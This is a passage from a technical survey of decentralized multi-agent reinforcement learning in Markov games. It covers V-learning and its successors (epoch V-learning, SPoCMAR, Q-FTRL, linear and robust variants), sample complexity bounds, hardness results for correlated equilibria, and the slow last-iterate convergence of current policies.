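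FTRL, which V-learning uses, can still have regret proportional to $K$. Suppose one of two actions is better in the first half of the episodes and worse by the same amount in the second half, and only the second half counts toward the regret. FTRL adds up all past losses, so it keeps favoring that action until the very end.

Erez and colleagues use mirror descent instead, with a penalty that strongly discourages small probabilities. They run it inside Blum and Mansour's construction for swap regret, and each update uses the last loss to predict the next one. If all players do this, the squared changes in their policies add up to only order $\ln K$ over all episodes, so the changes themselves add up to at most order $\sqrt{K \ln K}$. Each player also keeps every action's probability above some $\gamma$. The regret is then of order $\sqrt K/\gamma + \gamma K$ in $K$ and $\gamma$, and setting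 $\gamma$ to order $K^{-1/4}$ gives the rate $K^{3/4}$.

The rate is slow, since halving the average regret takes 16 times as many episodes. The theorem also requires $K \ge 16\,m^4H^4S^2A^8$, which is about 9.4 million for two players with two actions each, two steps and three states. If the players see only their own losses, the rate worsens to $K^{8/9}$, and halving the average regret takes 512 times as many episodes. This version assumes that play reaches every state with at least a fixed positive probability, whatever the players do, so that they can estimate their losses by repeating each policy for a block of episodes.

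The paper says the resulting mixture is an approximate correlated equilibrium, but its formula takes the best deviation separately for each episode. If that formula's value were small, the policies of a typical episode would be a near-Nash equilibrium, which the regret bound does not show. The bound does show that no single replacement rule without memory gains much on average over all episodes.

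Comparing a player's results only with those of Markov policies can be a weak test, which Foster and colleagues illustrate with a game much like the twice-played matching pennies described earlier. Suppose that in the matching pennies game player 2 plays heads twice in odd-numbered episodes and tails twice in even-numbered ones, while player 1 always chooses at random. Neither player has any regret against Markov policies. But a policy that remembers the first outcome earns player 1 3/2 per episode instead of 1, so player 1's regret against that policy is half the number of episodes.

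### Policies with memory and discounted games

Players can also keep their regret low against policies with memory, at a price that grows exponentially with the length of the game. Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar (2026), in *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games*, proved that each player's regret grows at most as

$$K^{\frac{3H-2}{3H+1}}$$

when all players run their algorithm and learn the exact expected losses of their own actions. For two steps the exponent is 4/7, and halving the average regret takes about five times as many episodes. For ten steps it is 28/31, and halving the average regret takes about 1,300 times as many. This is compatible with the hardness results, which concern numbers of episodes that are polynomial in the size of the game.

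The method is again a form of mirror descent, but with a separate learning rate for each step of the episode. The probability of reaching a history depends on the policies at earlier steps, so those policies must change much more slowly than later ones. The learning rate falls by a factor of $K^{3/(3H+1)}$ with each step back, so the rates at the first steps become tiny in long games.

The paper contrasts this with Erez and colleagues' work, saying that their sublinear bound requires players not to affect one another's transitions. But only their bound of order $\ln K$ has that restriction, and their $K^{3/4}$ and $K^{8/9}$ bounds cover general Markov games.

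Yorulmaz and colleagues then turn to discounted games, which may go on forever and in which a reward at step $h$ is multiplied by $\gamma^{h-1}$, for a discount factor $\gamma < 1$. Distant rewards hardly matter, so the players can learn a shortened game and act arbitrarily afterwards. With $\gamma = 0.9$, 51 steps are enough for an error of 0.1. The required length grows only as $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$, so for fixed $\gamma$ the number of episodes is of order $(1/\varepsilon)^{O(\ln(1/\varepsilon))}$ up to further factors, which is more than polynomial but less than exponential. Still, for 51 steps and two players with two actions each, the theorem requires more than $10^{400}$ episodes. In the paper's tests on four small episodic games, the equilibrium gap fell within 1,000 episodes, so the guarantee is very pessimistic for such games.

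A polynomial number of episodes is probably not enough. Assuming that the standard PPAD-complete problem takes exponential time, Yorulmaz and colleagues proved that, for any fixed discount factor, no polynomial-time algorithm can find a mixture of polynomially many product policies that is a CCE up to a certain polynomially small error. Their proof puts the repeated matrix game of Foster and colleagues at the start of a discounted game. The repeated game needs only about $\ln n$ rounds, so discounting shrinks its payoffs by only a polynomial factor.

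### When one player controls the transitions

In some games, low regret is easy to achieve, but an equilibrium that needs no common seed at the start is still hard to find. *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) studies discounted games in which all players affect the rewards but only one, the controller, affects the next state. The controller faces fixed transitions with changing rewards, a problem that efficient algorithms can solve. The other players cannot influence which states they visit, so each has an ordinary low-regret problem. If all players learn this way, the average of their play approaches a CCE with respect to deviations that use the same rule at every visit to a state. To play this CCE afterwards, the players use a common seed to draw one past policy and keep to it.

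One might prefer a stationary Markov CCE, which needs no such draw at the start. It has one joint distribution over actions for each state, and a signal is drawn afresh from that distribution at every visit. Farina and colleagues proved that computing one approximately is PPAD-complete, even for two players with two actions each and any fixed discount factor of at least 1/16. The problem is PPAD-hard even for a constant error if the equilibrium must rule out gains from deviating at every starting state. If it must rule them out only on average over starting states, the problem is still hard for a polynomially small error, but hardness for a constant error depends on an unproved conjecture.

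Earlier hardness proofs for stationary CCEs used games in which only one player acts in each state. Correlation has no effect in such games, so finding a CCE is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium. The problem is still hard when one player controls the transitions in every state, even though a CCE can then be truly correlated. The seed is therefore essential in these games, because it links the players' behaviour in one state to their behaviour in another, which a fresh signal at each visit cannot do.

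### Which correlated equilibrium V-learning reaches

V-learning with swap-regret bandits finds a correlated equilibrium in which each player learns its recommended action for a state only when play reaches that state. In a stricter version, the normal-form correlated equilibrium, a trusted mediator draws a complete policy for every player before the game and privately shows each player its own. No player can gain by deviating, even after seeing its recommended actions for states that play may never reach.

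*Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games* (Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) shows the difference with a two-step game. Player 1 can stop and receive 5/4, or enter a coordination game in which both players choose B or S. If both choose B, player 1 earns 2 and player 2 earns 1. If both choose S, the payoffs are swapped. If their choices differ, both earn nothing. Suppose the mediator tosses a coin to decide whether to recommend B to both players or S to both.

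Entering is worth 3/2 to player 1 on average, more than the 5/4 it earns by stopping. If player 1 learns its second action only after entering, it will enter and then follow the recommendation, since the other action would earn nothing. This is a correlated equilibrium of the kind V-learning finds. But if player 1 sees its whole policy in advance, it does better to stop when the policy contains S, because entering is then worth only 1. By stopping in that case, it earns 2 or 5/4 with equal probability, or 13/8 on average, a gain of 1/8.

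V-learning's players could profit in the same way by using the seed to look ahead, and V-learning's guarantee does not cover this. If the training episodes contain both outcomes, player 1 can look up its second-step policy and stop when that policy prescribes S.

Anagnostides and colleagues also give an algorithm for the stricter equilibrium. It works backwards from the last step, but at each state it uses only correlated equilibria in which a player's expected payoff is the same whatever action the mediator recommends to them. The coin toss between B and S fails this test, because player 1's payoff is 2 after B and 1 after S. Always recommending B and always recommending S both pass, and player 1 enters in the first case and stops in the second. The algorithm tries a grid of possible payoffs for all players and solves a linear program for each combination. The mediator draws the recommendations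 for different states independently, so reading them in advance reveals nothing useful about the value of a later state.

Up to a polynomial in the number of bits that describe the game, the running time is

$$S \left(\frac{AH}{\varepsilon}\right)^{O(m)}.$$

For a fixed number of players, this is polynomial in the size of the game and in $1/\varepsilon$. Earlier methods that keep swap regret low over complete policies take time exponential in $1/\varepsilon$. The new algorithm requires knowledge of the game and central control of the recommendations, and its computation grows exponentially with the number of players. With 10 actions, 10 steps, an error of 0.1 and an exponent of exactly $m$, the factor in brackets would be $10^{30}$ for ten players.

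A much better result is unlikely if the mediator must draw its recommendations independently across states, as this algorithm does. Anagnostides and colleagues proved that the problem is then PPAD-hard even with two steps. Their result holds for $m+1$ players with two actions each in every state and an error of order $1/m$, and for three players with a constant number of states and an exponentially small error. The proofs do not cover mediators that correlate their recommendations across states, so a faster algorithm using such a mediator remains possible.

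## Fewer episodes, less memory and larger state spaces (from 2021)

V-learning needs on the order of $H^5SA/\varepsilon^2$ episodes to reach a CCE, which is $H^2$ times the lower bound. It also needs a bandit algorithm with low weighted regret and a table with an entry for every state, and its output policy refers back to every training episode. Several groups have tried to remove these limitations since 2021, but fixing one has often made another worse.

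### Epochs instead of a weighted average

V-learning's learning rate gives recent visits more weight than old ones. In *On Improving Model-Free Algorithms for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Mao, Yang and colleagues (2021) get a similar effect by dividing the visits to each state into blocks, or epochs, as Zihan Zhang and colleagues had done for Q-learning in 2020. The 2021 method is called stage-based V-learning or epoch V-learning. The first epoch at a state and step has $H$ visits, and each later epoch is $1+1/H$ times as long as the one before, rounded down.

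During an epoch, the state's value estimate does not change, and the player runs a bandit algorithm that started from scratch when the epoch began. After an epoch of $n$ visits, the player sets

$$V_h(s) \leftarrow \min\left\{H+1-h,\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(r_j + V_{h+1}(s'_j)\right) + 6\sqrt{\frac{H^2A\iota}{n}}\right\},$$

where the sum covers only the visits in that epoch. The bandit then forgets its losses and returns to uniform play.

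With $H = 10$, the epochs last 10, 11, 12 visits and so on. The 28th ends at visit 959 and the 29th at visit 1,053. At the thousandth visit, the estimate is a plain average over visits 874 to 959, plus the bonus. It does not use the first 873 visits, and visits after the 959th will not count until the current epoch ends.

Because all visits in an epoch have the same weight, the bandit needs only low ordinary regret. The player knows an epoch's length when it begins, so the learning rate can stay constant within the epoch. Any adversarial bandit algorithm with a high-probability regret bound therefore works, and its analysis carries over unchanged. Mao and colleagues use exponential weights with Neu's implicit exploration for the CCE, and Blum and Mansour's construction for the CE. The bandit still has to be adversarial because the other players keep learning and the next states' epochs end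 at different times.

Errors still do not compound over the steps of an episode, because each visit's total weight in later estimates is at most $1+1/H$, which is the total in V-learning. For example, each of the 86 visits in the 28th epoch has a weight of 1/86 in the estimate that the player uses during the 94 visits of the 29th, so its total weight is 94/86, or about 1.09.

The output policy is also simpler. The players still retrace a chain of past episodes with a shared seed, but at each step they pick uniformly among the visits of the preceding epoch. An epoch contains roughly a fraction $1/H$ of all visits so far, so the bonus after $t$ visits is of order $\sqrt{H^3A\iota/t}$, as in V-learning. The sample bounds are therefore also the same: $H^5SA/\varepsilon^2$ episodes for a CCE and $H^5SA^2/\varepsilon^2$ for a CE. (The introduction of the paper prints $A^2$ for the CCE as well,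 but the theorem has $A$.)

The drawback is that players throw away most of their data and keep relearning. In the example, the bandit has reset to uniform play 28 times by the thousandth visit. The constants are also no better than before. With ten actions and $\iota = 38$, as in the ten-player example, the bonus exceeds 10 until an epoch has about 13,700 visits. A starting state therefore needs about 150,000 visits before its estimate can fall below the cap.

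Epochs have nevertheless become standard. *$\widetilde{O}(T^{-1})$ Convergence to (Coarse) Correlated Equilibria...* (2024) uses them so that known regret bounds for matrix games apply at every state, and a 2026 result on arbitrary opponents also builds on epoch V-learning.

### A Markov output policy

Epoch V-learning still returns a nested mixture. Monotonic V-learning avoids this in zero-sum games, but its argument relies on the equilibrium value being unique. For general-sum games, *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang, 2022) gives an algorithm, SPoCMAR, that outputs a Markov CCE, which has one joint distribution over actions for each state and step.

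Daskalakis and colleagues also proved that stationary Markov CCEs are hard to compute, so the distribution must be allowed to change from step to step. If it may do so and the game is known, a Markov CCE is easy to compute by working backwards from the last step and solving a linear program at each state. SPoCMAR does the same in an unknown game, using bandits instead of linear programs. It works in rounds, and each round goes through the steps in reverse order.

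1. To learn step $h$, the players restart their bandits at every state. They use policies from earlier rounds to reach step $h$, let the bandits choose the actions there, and play $K$ episodes with each of these earlier policies.
2. The bandits' losses contain the value estimates for step $h+1$, which the round has already settled. A state that earlier rounds have not reached often enough counts as worth the maximum, $H+1-h$.
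3. When step $h$ is finished, each frequently reached state's value estimate is the average of what the player received there. The new joint policy at that state repeats the joint action from a randomly chosen visit.
4. After step 1 is finished, the players test the complete policy and count how often it reaches each state. If it reaches a new state with a frequency of at least $p$, they keep it as a way of getting there and begin another round. If it reaches no new state, they stop and return it.

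SPoCMAR has one estimate per state in each round, and that estimate describes one distribution, so its output policy does not have to retrace the history of training as V-learning's does. Because the policy is Markov, a player who deviates from it also gains nothing from remembering past play.

The sample bound is much worse than V-learning's, at order

$$\frac{H^{10}S^3A}{\varepsilon^3}$$

episodes up to logarithmic factors. The extra factor of $1/\varepsilon$ comes from states that are hard to reach. The players can ignore states that they reach with probability below $p$, but only if $p$ is small enough for all such states together to cost less than $\varepsilon$. So $p$ must be of order $\varepsilon/S$ for a fixed $H$. A bandit needs order $1/\varepsilon^2$ visits, and reaching a state that often takes $1/p$ times as many episodes, which gives $S/\varepsilon^3$. The other two factors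 of $S$ come from the number of rounds, which is at most $HS+1$, and the number of policies to replay at each step. With 10 steps, 100 states, 10 actions and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the bound is $10^{20}$ episodes, compared with $10^{10}$ for V-learning.

A Markov policy can take more memory than V-learning's policy. SPoCMAR specifies its policy by a list of the joint actions played in the last round. In this example, if SPoCMAR uses all the episodes that its bound allows, the last round has about $10^{17}$ episodes, and each player stores that many actions. A V-learning player stores the changes in its policies, which come to $10^{12}$ numbers. SPoCMAR's players also need shared random numbers during training, because the policies they follow to reach step $h$ are correlated, whereas V-learning's players need a shared seed only after training.

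### Sampling any state and action

In 2022, Li, Chi and colleagues removed V-learning's excess factor of $H^2$ by giving the learner a simulator (*Minimax-Optimal Multi-Agent RL in Markov Games With a Generative Model*). The learner can choose any step, state and joint action and receive a random next state and the rewards, instead of playing episodes from the starting state.

Their algorithm, Q-FTRL, also finishes each step before moving to the previous one. In each round at step $h$, it uses the simulator to sample every action of player $i$ once in every state, with the other players' actions drawn from their current policies. The player therefore gets an estimated payoff for all its actions, whereas in V-learning it gets the payoff of only one. It then updates its policy by FTRL. Each player keeps Q values only for its own actions, so its table does not grow with the number of joint actions,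 and it does not need to see what the others did.

Two things improve the dependence on $H$. First, the values for step $h+1$ are final when learning at step $h$ begins, so the player has no crude early estimates to forget. Second, Li and colleagues proved a regret bound for FTRL that depends on the variance of the payoffs instead of their full range, and chose a bonus to match it, much as Jin and colleagues had suggested for V-learning.

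Q-FTRL finds a CCE with order

$$\frac{H^4S\sum_{i=1}^m A_i}{\varepsilon^2}$$

samples, and the bound holds for every $\varepsilon$ up to $H$. In two-player zero-sum games the result is a Nash equilibrium. The output policy is Markov.

Q-FTRL's bound counts single transitions, while V-learning's $H^5SA/\varepsilon^2$ counts episodes of $H$ transitions each. In transitions, V-learning needs order $H^6SA/\varepsilon^2$, so Q-FTRL's bound is better by a factor of $H^2$. The table converts all bounds to transitions. Its last column gives their values for 10 players with 10 actions each, 10 steps, 100 states and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, without constants and logarithms.

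| Algorithm | Sampling | Output policy | Transitions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-learning, with or without epochs | Ordinary play | Nested mixture | $H^6SA/\varepsilon^2$ | $10^{11}$ |
| SPoCMAR | Ordinary play | Markov | $H^{11}S^3A/\varepsilon^3$ | $10^{21}$ |
| Q-FTRL | Any state and action | Markov | $H^4S\sum_i A_i/\varepsilon^2$ | $10^{10}$ |
| Lower bound | Either | Any | $H^4SA/\varepsilon^2$ | $10^9$ |

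Compared with V-learning's bound, Q-FTRL's is smaller by a factor of 100 from the horizon but larger by a factor of ten from the action counts, which it sums over the players. The sum appears because each Q-FTRL sample tests one player's action, while each V-learning episode gives feedback to all players. If all players have the same number of actions, V-learning has the better bound when there are more than $H^2$ players, which is 100 here.

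Chen and colleagues conjecture in their 2026 monograph that the lower bound is tight, so that some algorithm needs only order $H^4SA/\varepsilon^2$ transitions, where $A$ is the largest action count. They conjecture this because V-learning already achieves this dependence on $A$, though with too many factors of $H$. They leave open whether Q-FTRL or a related algorithm can be improved to match the bound.

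The Q-FTRL result does not carry over to ordinary play because it relies on a simulator, which removes the problem of reaching a state. The monograph describes V-learning's dependence on the horizon in ordinary play as suboptimal. For two opposed players, Nash-VI achieves the optimal power of $H$ in ordinary play, but its bound contains the product of the action counts.

### State spaces too large for a table

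When a player keeps a separate table entry for each state, what it learns in one state does not help it in any other. If there are more states than it could ever visit, it has to generalise from those it has seen. In 2023, Cui, Zhang and Du and *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency* independently proposed ways to do this in which each player generalises only over states and its own actions.

Both use an independent linear model. Player $i$ knows $d$ features $\phi_i(s,a_i)$ of the state and its own action. If the other players follow a policy $\pi_{-i}$, player $i$'s expected reward is linear in these features, and so are the probabilities of the next state:

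$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{a}_{-i} \sim \pi_{-i}(s)}\left[r_{i,h}(s,\mathbf{a})\right] = \phi_i(s,a_i)^\top \theta, \qquad \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{a}_{-i} \sim \pi_{-i}(s)}\left[P_h(s' \mid s,\mathbf{a})\right] = \phi_i(s,a_i)^\top \mu(s').$$

The unknown $\theta$ and $\mu$ depend on $\pi_{-i}$ and the step. The tabular case is a special case with one feature for each pair of a state and one of the player's own actions. With 100 states and ten players with ten actions each, each player has 1,000 features. Earlier linear models used features of the joint action, which would require $10^{12}$ features in this example.

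How restrictive the equations are depends on which policies of the other players they must cover. Gai and Shi (2026), in *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games*, state them for every joint policy, which is a very strong requirement. Take two policies of the other players that differ only in state $s$. Player $i$'s expected rewards can then differ only in $s$, so subtracting the two values of $\theta$ gives a linear function of the features that is zero in every other state. If the other players' actions affect player $i$'s reward in 1,000 states, there are 1,000 such functions, each nonzero in a different state, so $d \ge 1{,}000$. The features then save nothing over a table in those states. *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency* also warns that too rich a class of policies makes the game "essentially tabular".

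The two papers from 2023 therefore assume less. They require that if a player's estimate for step $h+1$ is linear in its features, then the expected reward plus the expected next estimate is also linear, whenever the players' policies belong to a certain class. In *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency*, the class contains the policies that always take the action with the largest value of some linear function. Changing such a function usually changes play in many states at once, so the argument about a single state no longer applies. In the work of Cui, Zhang and Du, the class depends on the algorithm and generally contains more complicated policies.

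V-learning's update does not extend easily to this setting. Its estimates describe a nested mixture that the players never play during training, and it is unclear how to fit a linear function to such estimates one visit at a time. *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency* instead uses V-learning with policy replay. In iteration $t$, the players have $t$ policies from earlier iterations and build a new one backwards from the last step.

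1. To collect data for step $h$, they draw one of the $t$ earlier policies at random in each episode and follow it up to that step.
2. At step $h$, each player runs a no-regret algorithm on its own actions for $t$ rounds, using value estimates for step $h+1$ that are already fixed. The average of the joint strategies they used becomes the new policy for step $h$.
3. Each player fits a new optimistic value function for step $h$ by regression.

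Replay serves the same purpose as SPoCMAR's collection of policies. The data come from all the parts of the game that earlier policies reached, so the new estimates are not limited to the parts the latest policy visits. Each iteration relearns all the values instead of adjusting old ones, and the algorithm outputs one of the resulting Markov policies, chosen at random.

The no-regret algorithm has to keep regret low at every state, including states the players have hardly visited. In the linear model, a player can estimate the losses of all its actions from its features and pass them to a full-information learner. *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency* uses a form of follow-the-perturbed-leader, which adds random noise to past losses and takes the action with the lowest total. Cui, Zhang and Du use exponential weights.

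An accelerated version of policy replay finds a Markov CCE in a number of episodes that grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$ and polynomially in the number of players and in $d$. It uses a doubling rule for the replay and needs a little communication between the players. Cui, Zhang and Du's bound grows as $1/\varepsilon^4$, so halving the error multiplies it by 16 instead of four. Their bound scales better with the number of actions but worse with $d$ and $H$. Since the assumptions differ too, neither result replaces the other. Cui, Zhang and Du also cover correlated equilibria, games that fit the linear model only approximately, and linear Markov potential games.

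Both methods also improve on SPoCMAR in games small enough for a table. They find a Markov CCE at the rate $1/\varepsilon^2$, so the additional factor of $1/\varepsilon$ in SPoCMAR's rate comes from its method and is not needed to learn Markov policies.

For value functions that are not linear, *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency* has a second algorithm with a weaker guarantee. It finds a policy from which no player gains by switching to another policy in a given class, though a player may still gain by switching to one outside it.

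### Robust games

Players who train in a simulator may later face slightly different transition probabilities. In a robust Markov game, each player judges a policy by its worst-case return over all transition probabilities close to the nominal ones. Jiao and Li (2024), in *Minimax-Optimal Multi-Agent Robust Reinforcement Learning*, adapted Q-FTRL to the case where, with probability $R$, an adversary can replace the nominal distribution with one of its choice. Their bound on the number of simulator samples is of order $H^3S\sum_i A_i \min\{H, 1/R\}/\varepsilon^2$.

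*Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, 2026) lets the adversary move up to a share $\rho_i$ of the probability to other next states. The worst-case value is not linear in the nominal probabilities, so a single sampled next state no longer gives the unbiased loss that the bandits in V-learning require. In each round, Wang's algorithm draws a batch of next states for the joint action played, and all players use this batch to update exponential weights with implicit exploration. The algorithm needs on the order of $SAH^5D^4/\varepsilon^4$ samples, where $D$ is the largest of the players' values of $\min\{H, 1/\rho_i\}$. The number of rounds and the batch size each contribute a factor of $1/\varepsilon^2$. Earlier bounds for this model that assumed no further conditions grew with the number of joint actions.

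Gai and Shi combine robustness with the independent linear model and need order $H^9d^3/\varepsilon^4$ simulator samples. Their adversary acts on the transition probabilities averaged over the other players' actions, which avoids the averaging problem that Wang has to solve. They also analyze learning by playing episodes, where the players can sample transitions from anywhere in the allowed range and regret is of order $dAH^2\sqrt{K}$.

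### Aggregative games and the experiments

*Decentralized MARL for Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in Aggregative Markov Games* (Huang, Mu and Chen, 2026) adapts epoch V-learning to aggregative games, in which a player's reward depends only on its own action and a summary of the others' actions, such as total demand in a market. Players observe this summary at every visit. If it varies a lot during an epoch, the next epoch is longer by the usual factor of $1+1/H$; otherwise the length grows more slowly. The bandit is Tsallis-INF, a form of FTRL with a different penalty, whose regret bound has no logarithmic factor.

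The sample bound, $H^5SA/\varepsilon^2$, is the same as for general games, so the additional information does not reduce the number of episodes in theory. The theorem also has two weak points. Its proof applies the regret bound of Tsallis-INF at all states and episodes at once, but that bound holds only on average over the learner's random choices. The algorithm also rounds epoch lengths down, so epochs stay at their initial length of $H$ visits unless the variation in some epoch reaches its preset maximum. With epochs that short, the bonus would stay large forever.

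Huang and colleagues tested the algorithm on a game with two fishermen, two steps and two states, a high and a low fish stock. Each fisherman fishes mildly with 3 nets or intensively with 5. If both fish mildly, the stock is certain to be high at the next step. If both fish intensively, a high stock stays high with probability 1/5, and a low stock stays low. After enough episodes, each player's reward, which was not rescaled to [0,1], settled at about 19.2 to 19.5. This was higher than with independent Q-learning, in which each player ignores the other. Rewards fluctuated at the start of each epoch, when the bandits restarted, and then became stable.

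Experiments are rare in this literature and use very small games. Mao and colleagues ran epoch V-learning on two such games, GoodState and BoxPushing, and averaged the results over 20 runs. The algorithm got higher rewards than independent Q-learning, and in some cases its rewards came close to those of a central controller that chose every player's actions.

Both groups plotted the rewards of the players' current policies. Rewards do not show whether a player could gain by deviating, so these plots do not measure the distance to a CCE. They also do not test the theorems, which concern the output policy. In both experiments, however, the current policies settled down on their own, which does not follow from any theorem about V-learning's output policy.

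## Whether current policies converge, and how fast (from 2021)

V-learning's guarantee applies to its output policy, not to the players' current policies. If the current policies approach an equilibrium, which is called last-iterate convergence, the players could discard their old ones. This matters most beyond small tabular games, because it is unclear how to average policies represented by neural networks (Fiegel, Menard and colleagues, 2025, *The Harder Path*).

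### Circling in matching pennies

Exponential weights does not have this property, even without bandit noise. In matching pennies, let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities with which players 1 and 2 play heads, and let player 1 win if the picks agree. Heads earns player 1 $2q-1$ more than tails on average, and it earns player 2 $1-2p$ more. If the players see these averages, exponential weights with learning rate $\eta$ updates the log odds $x = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ and $y = \ln\frac{q}{1-q}$ by

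$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta\,(2q_t - 1), \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t - \eta\,(2p_t - 1).$$

When player 1 favours heads, player 2 drifts to tails. Player 1 then follows to tails, player 2 returns to heads, and so on. In the limit of a tiny learning rate, the product $p(1-p)\,q(1-q)$ stays constant. It equals 1/16 at the equilibrium and 0.0225 at $p = 0.9$, $q = 0.5$, so players who start at the second point circle the equilibrium forever. The sum of their possible gains from deviating stays between 0.4 and 0.63. The averages still converge. After a full circle, $x$ returns to its starting value, so $2q-1$ must have averaged zero and $q$ must have averaged 1/2.

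*Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) proved that changing the penalty in FTRL does not make the current policies converge. In every zero-sum game with an equilibrium that uses all actions, almost every path in continuous time returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often.

Real learning proceeds in rounds, and each update moves the players along a line tangent to the closed curve they are on, so they land outside it. Near the equilibrium, each round multiplies their distance from it in log odds by $\sqrt{1+\eta^2/4}$. With $\eta = 0.1$, a circle takes about 126 rounds, and after 1,000 rounds the distance has grown 3.5-fold. *Multi-Agent Learning in Network Zero-Sum Games is a Hamiltonian System* (2019) proves that FTRL never moves closer to a fully mixed equilibrium, in a suitable measure of distance. *Chaos, Extremism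 and Optimism* (2020) extends the negative result for exponential weights to almost all zero-sum games. According to *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021), if the players update on sampled actions, their expected time to return to any closed region in the interior is infinite once they have left it.

V-learning differs slightly because it discounts old losses, which pulls its policies back towards uniform play. But bandit noise keeps them moving. The noise in the average loss shrinks as $1/\sqrt t$, but the algorithm multiplies that average by $\eta_t/\alpha_t$, which grows as $\sqrt t$, so the two effects cancel. In matching pennies with one state and one step, each player's probability of heads typically differs from 1/2 by about 0.12, however long the players train.

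### An entropy penalty

Cai, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Uncoupled and Convergent Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback*, gave the first convergence rate for current policies in matrix games with bandit feedback. Their algorithm is uncoupled, which means that each player sees only the state and its own actions and rewards, and that the players neither communicate nor share random numbers. It starts from EXP3-IX and adds one term to the loss estimate of every action:

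$$\tilde\ell_t(a) + \tau_t \ln p_t(a).$$

The logarithm is most negative for unlikely actions, so the term favours them and pulls the policy towards uniform play. This amounts to giving each player a small bonus for the entropy of its strategy. With $\tau = \eta = 0.1$ and exact losses, the players in matching pennies no longer spiral outwards, and their distance from equilibrium shrinks about 6,500-fold over 1,000 rounds.

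The penalty doesn't move the equilibrium of matching pennies, because that equilibrium is uniform. In general it moves the equilibrium by an amount of order $\tau$, so $\tau_t$ has to shrink over time, but shrinking it also weakens the pull relative to the bandit noise. Cai and colleagues balance these effects with $\tau_t = t^{-1/8}$ and a learning rate of $t^{-5/8}$. With high probability, the equilibrium gap of the current policies is then at most of order $t^{-1/8}$ in every round $t$, so halving this bound takes 256 times as many rounds. If only the expected gap is bounded, the rate improves to $t^{-1/6}$.

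In a Markov game, each state has its own copy of this algorithm, and the losses include the estimated value of the next state. When a value estimate changes, the matrix games at other states and their equilibria change too. Cai and colleagues therefore update the values more slowly than the policies. After $n$ visits to a state, the learning rate is $n^{-9/(9+\nu)}$ for its value and of order $n^{-5/(9+\nu)}$ for its policy, where $\nu$ is any positive constant.

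Their theorem covers discounted games in which the expected time to get from any state to any other is at most $L$, whatever stationary policies the players use. The gap of the current policies is of order $t^{-1/(9+\nu)}$, and the bound also contains the factor $L^{2+1/\nu}$. A smaller $\nu$ therefore gives a faster rate in $t$ but a much larger constant. With $L = 10$, the factor is 1,000 for $\nu = 1$ and $10^{12}$ for $\nu = 0.1$. Chen-Yu Wei and colleagues had given an algorithm for the same class of games in 2021, but its players need to know a bound on $L$ and must hold their policies fixed together for several rounds at a time.

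### Path convergence

The assumption about $L$ removes the exploration problem that V-learning's bonuses exist to solve. For games in which some states may be hard to reach, Cai and colleagues put a bonus back into the value update and prove a weaker property, path convergence. Let $Q^\star_s$ be the matrix of player 1's Q values in state $s$ when both players follow an equilibrium from the next step on, and let $x_t$ and $y_t$ be the players' current strategies in the state $s_t$ that play has reached. Path convergence means that

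$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ \max_{x,\,y}\left( x^\top Q^\star_{s_t}\, y_t - x_t^\top Q^\star_{s_t}\, y \right)$$

tends to zero. Each term is the equilibrium gap of a single matrix game, the one the players are in at that moment. The sum hardly registers a state that play rarely visits, so the players may hold poor policies there, and a player who deviated in order to reach such a state might still profit.

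Path convergence does imply that both players earn about the value of the game in the long run. It also rules out endless circling in the states that play keeps visiting. The rate is of order $T^{-1/10}$. It comes from a bound on the number of rounds in which the gap exceeds a threshold $u$, which is at most of order

$$\frac{S^2A^3}{u^9(1-\gamma)^{16}}$$

times the twentieth power of a logarithm, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. For 100 states, ten actions, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $u = 0.1$, the fraction alone is $10^{32}$. The theorem therefore establishes that convergence along the path is possible, and gives no idea of how long it takes in practice. The algorithm keeps the guarantees of Nash V-learning for the output policy and for Nash-value regret.

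### Why uncoupled players must converge slowly

Cai and colleagues asked whether current policies could approach equilibrium at the rate $t^{-1/2}$, as averages do. Fiegel and colleagues proved that they cannot if the players do not see each other's actions. Their proof uses matrix games in which player 1 has these expected losses, and player 2 gains what player 1 loses:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
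| **Up** | $2/3 - \theta$ | $1/3 + \theta$ |
| **Down** | $1/3$ | $2/3$ |

Player 2's equilibrium strategy is an even mix whatever $\theta$ is. Player 1 should play Up with probability $1/(2-6\theta)$, which is 0.515 for $\theta = 0.01$ and 0.485 for $\theta = -0.01$, so it has to find out the sign of $\theta$. If player 2 plays Left with probability $1/2 + \delta$, Up costs player 1

$$\frac12 + \frac{\delta}{3} - 2\delta\theta$$

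on average, and Down costs $1/2 - \delta/3$. The unknown $\theta$ appears only multiplied by $\delta$. Against an opponent at equilibrium, where $\delta = 0$, both actions lose half the time and player 1 learns nothing.

Detecting a difference of size $\delta\theta$ takes on the order of $1/(\delta\theta)^2$ rounds. If player 2 kept $\delta$ large, $T$ rounds would be enough to detect any $\theta$ larger than about $T^{-1/2}$. But last-iterate convergence requires $\delta$ to shrink along with the gap. If the gap is of order $f$ after $T$ rounds, $\delta$ and the smallest detectable $\theta$ are both of order $f$, so $T f^4$ is about 1 and $f$ is about $T^{-1/4}$.

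This rate applies to the root mean square of the gap. For the expected gap, the lower bound is of order $T^{-1/3}$, because the players can then play badly in a small fraction of rounds. Fiegel and colleagues match this bound by running EXP3-IX in about $T^{2/3}$ of the $T$ rounds and playing its average policies in the rest. The players need a shared seed so that they explore in the same rounds, and they still have to compute averages.

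Matrix games are a special case of Markov games, so the lower bound also applies to V-learning, whatever bandit algorithm its players use. Ignoring constants, V-learning's mixture reaches an error of 0.01 after about $10^4$ rounds, whereas current policies need about $10^8$ rounds to get the root mean square of their gap that low.

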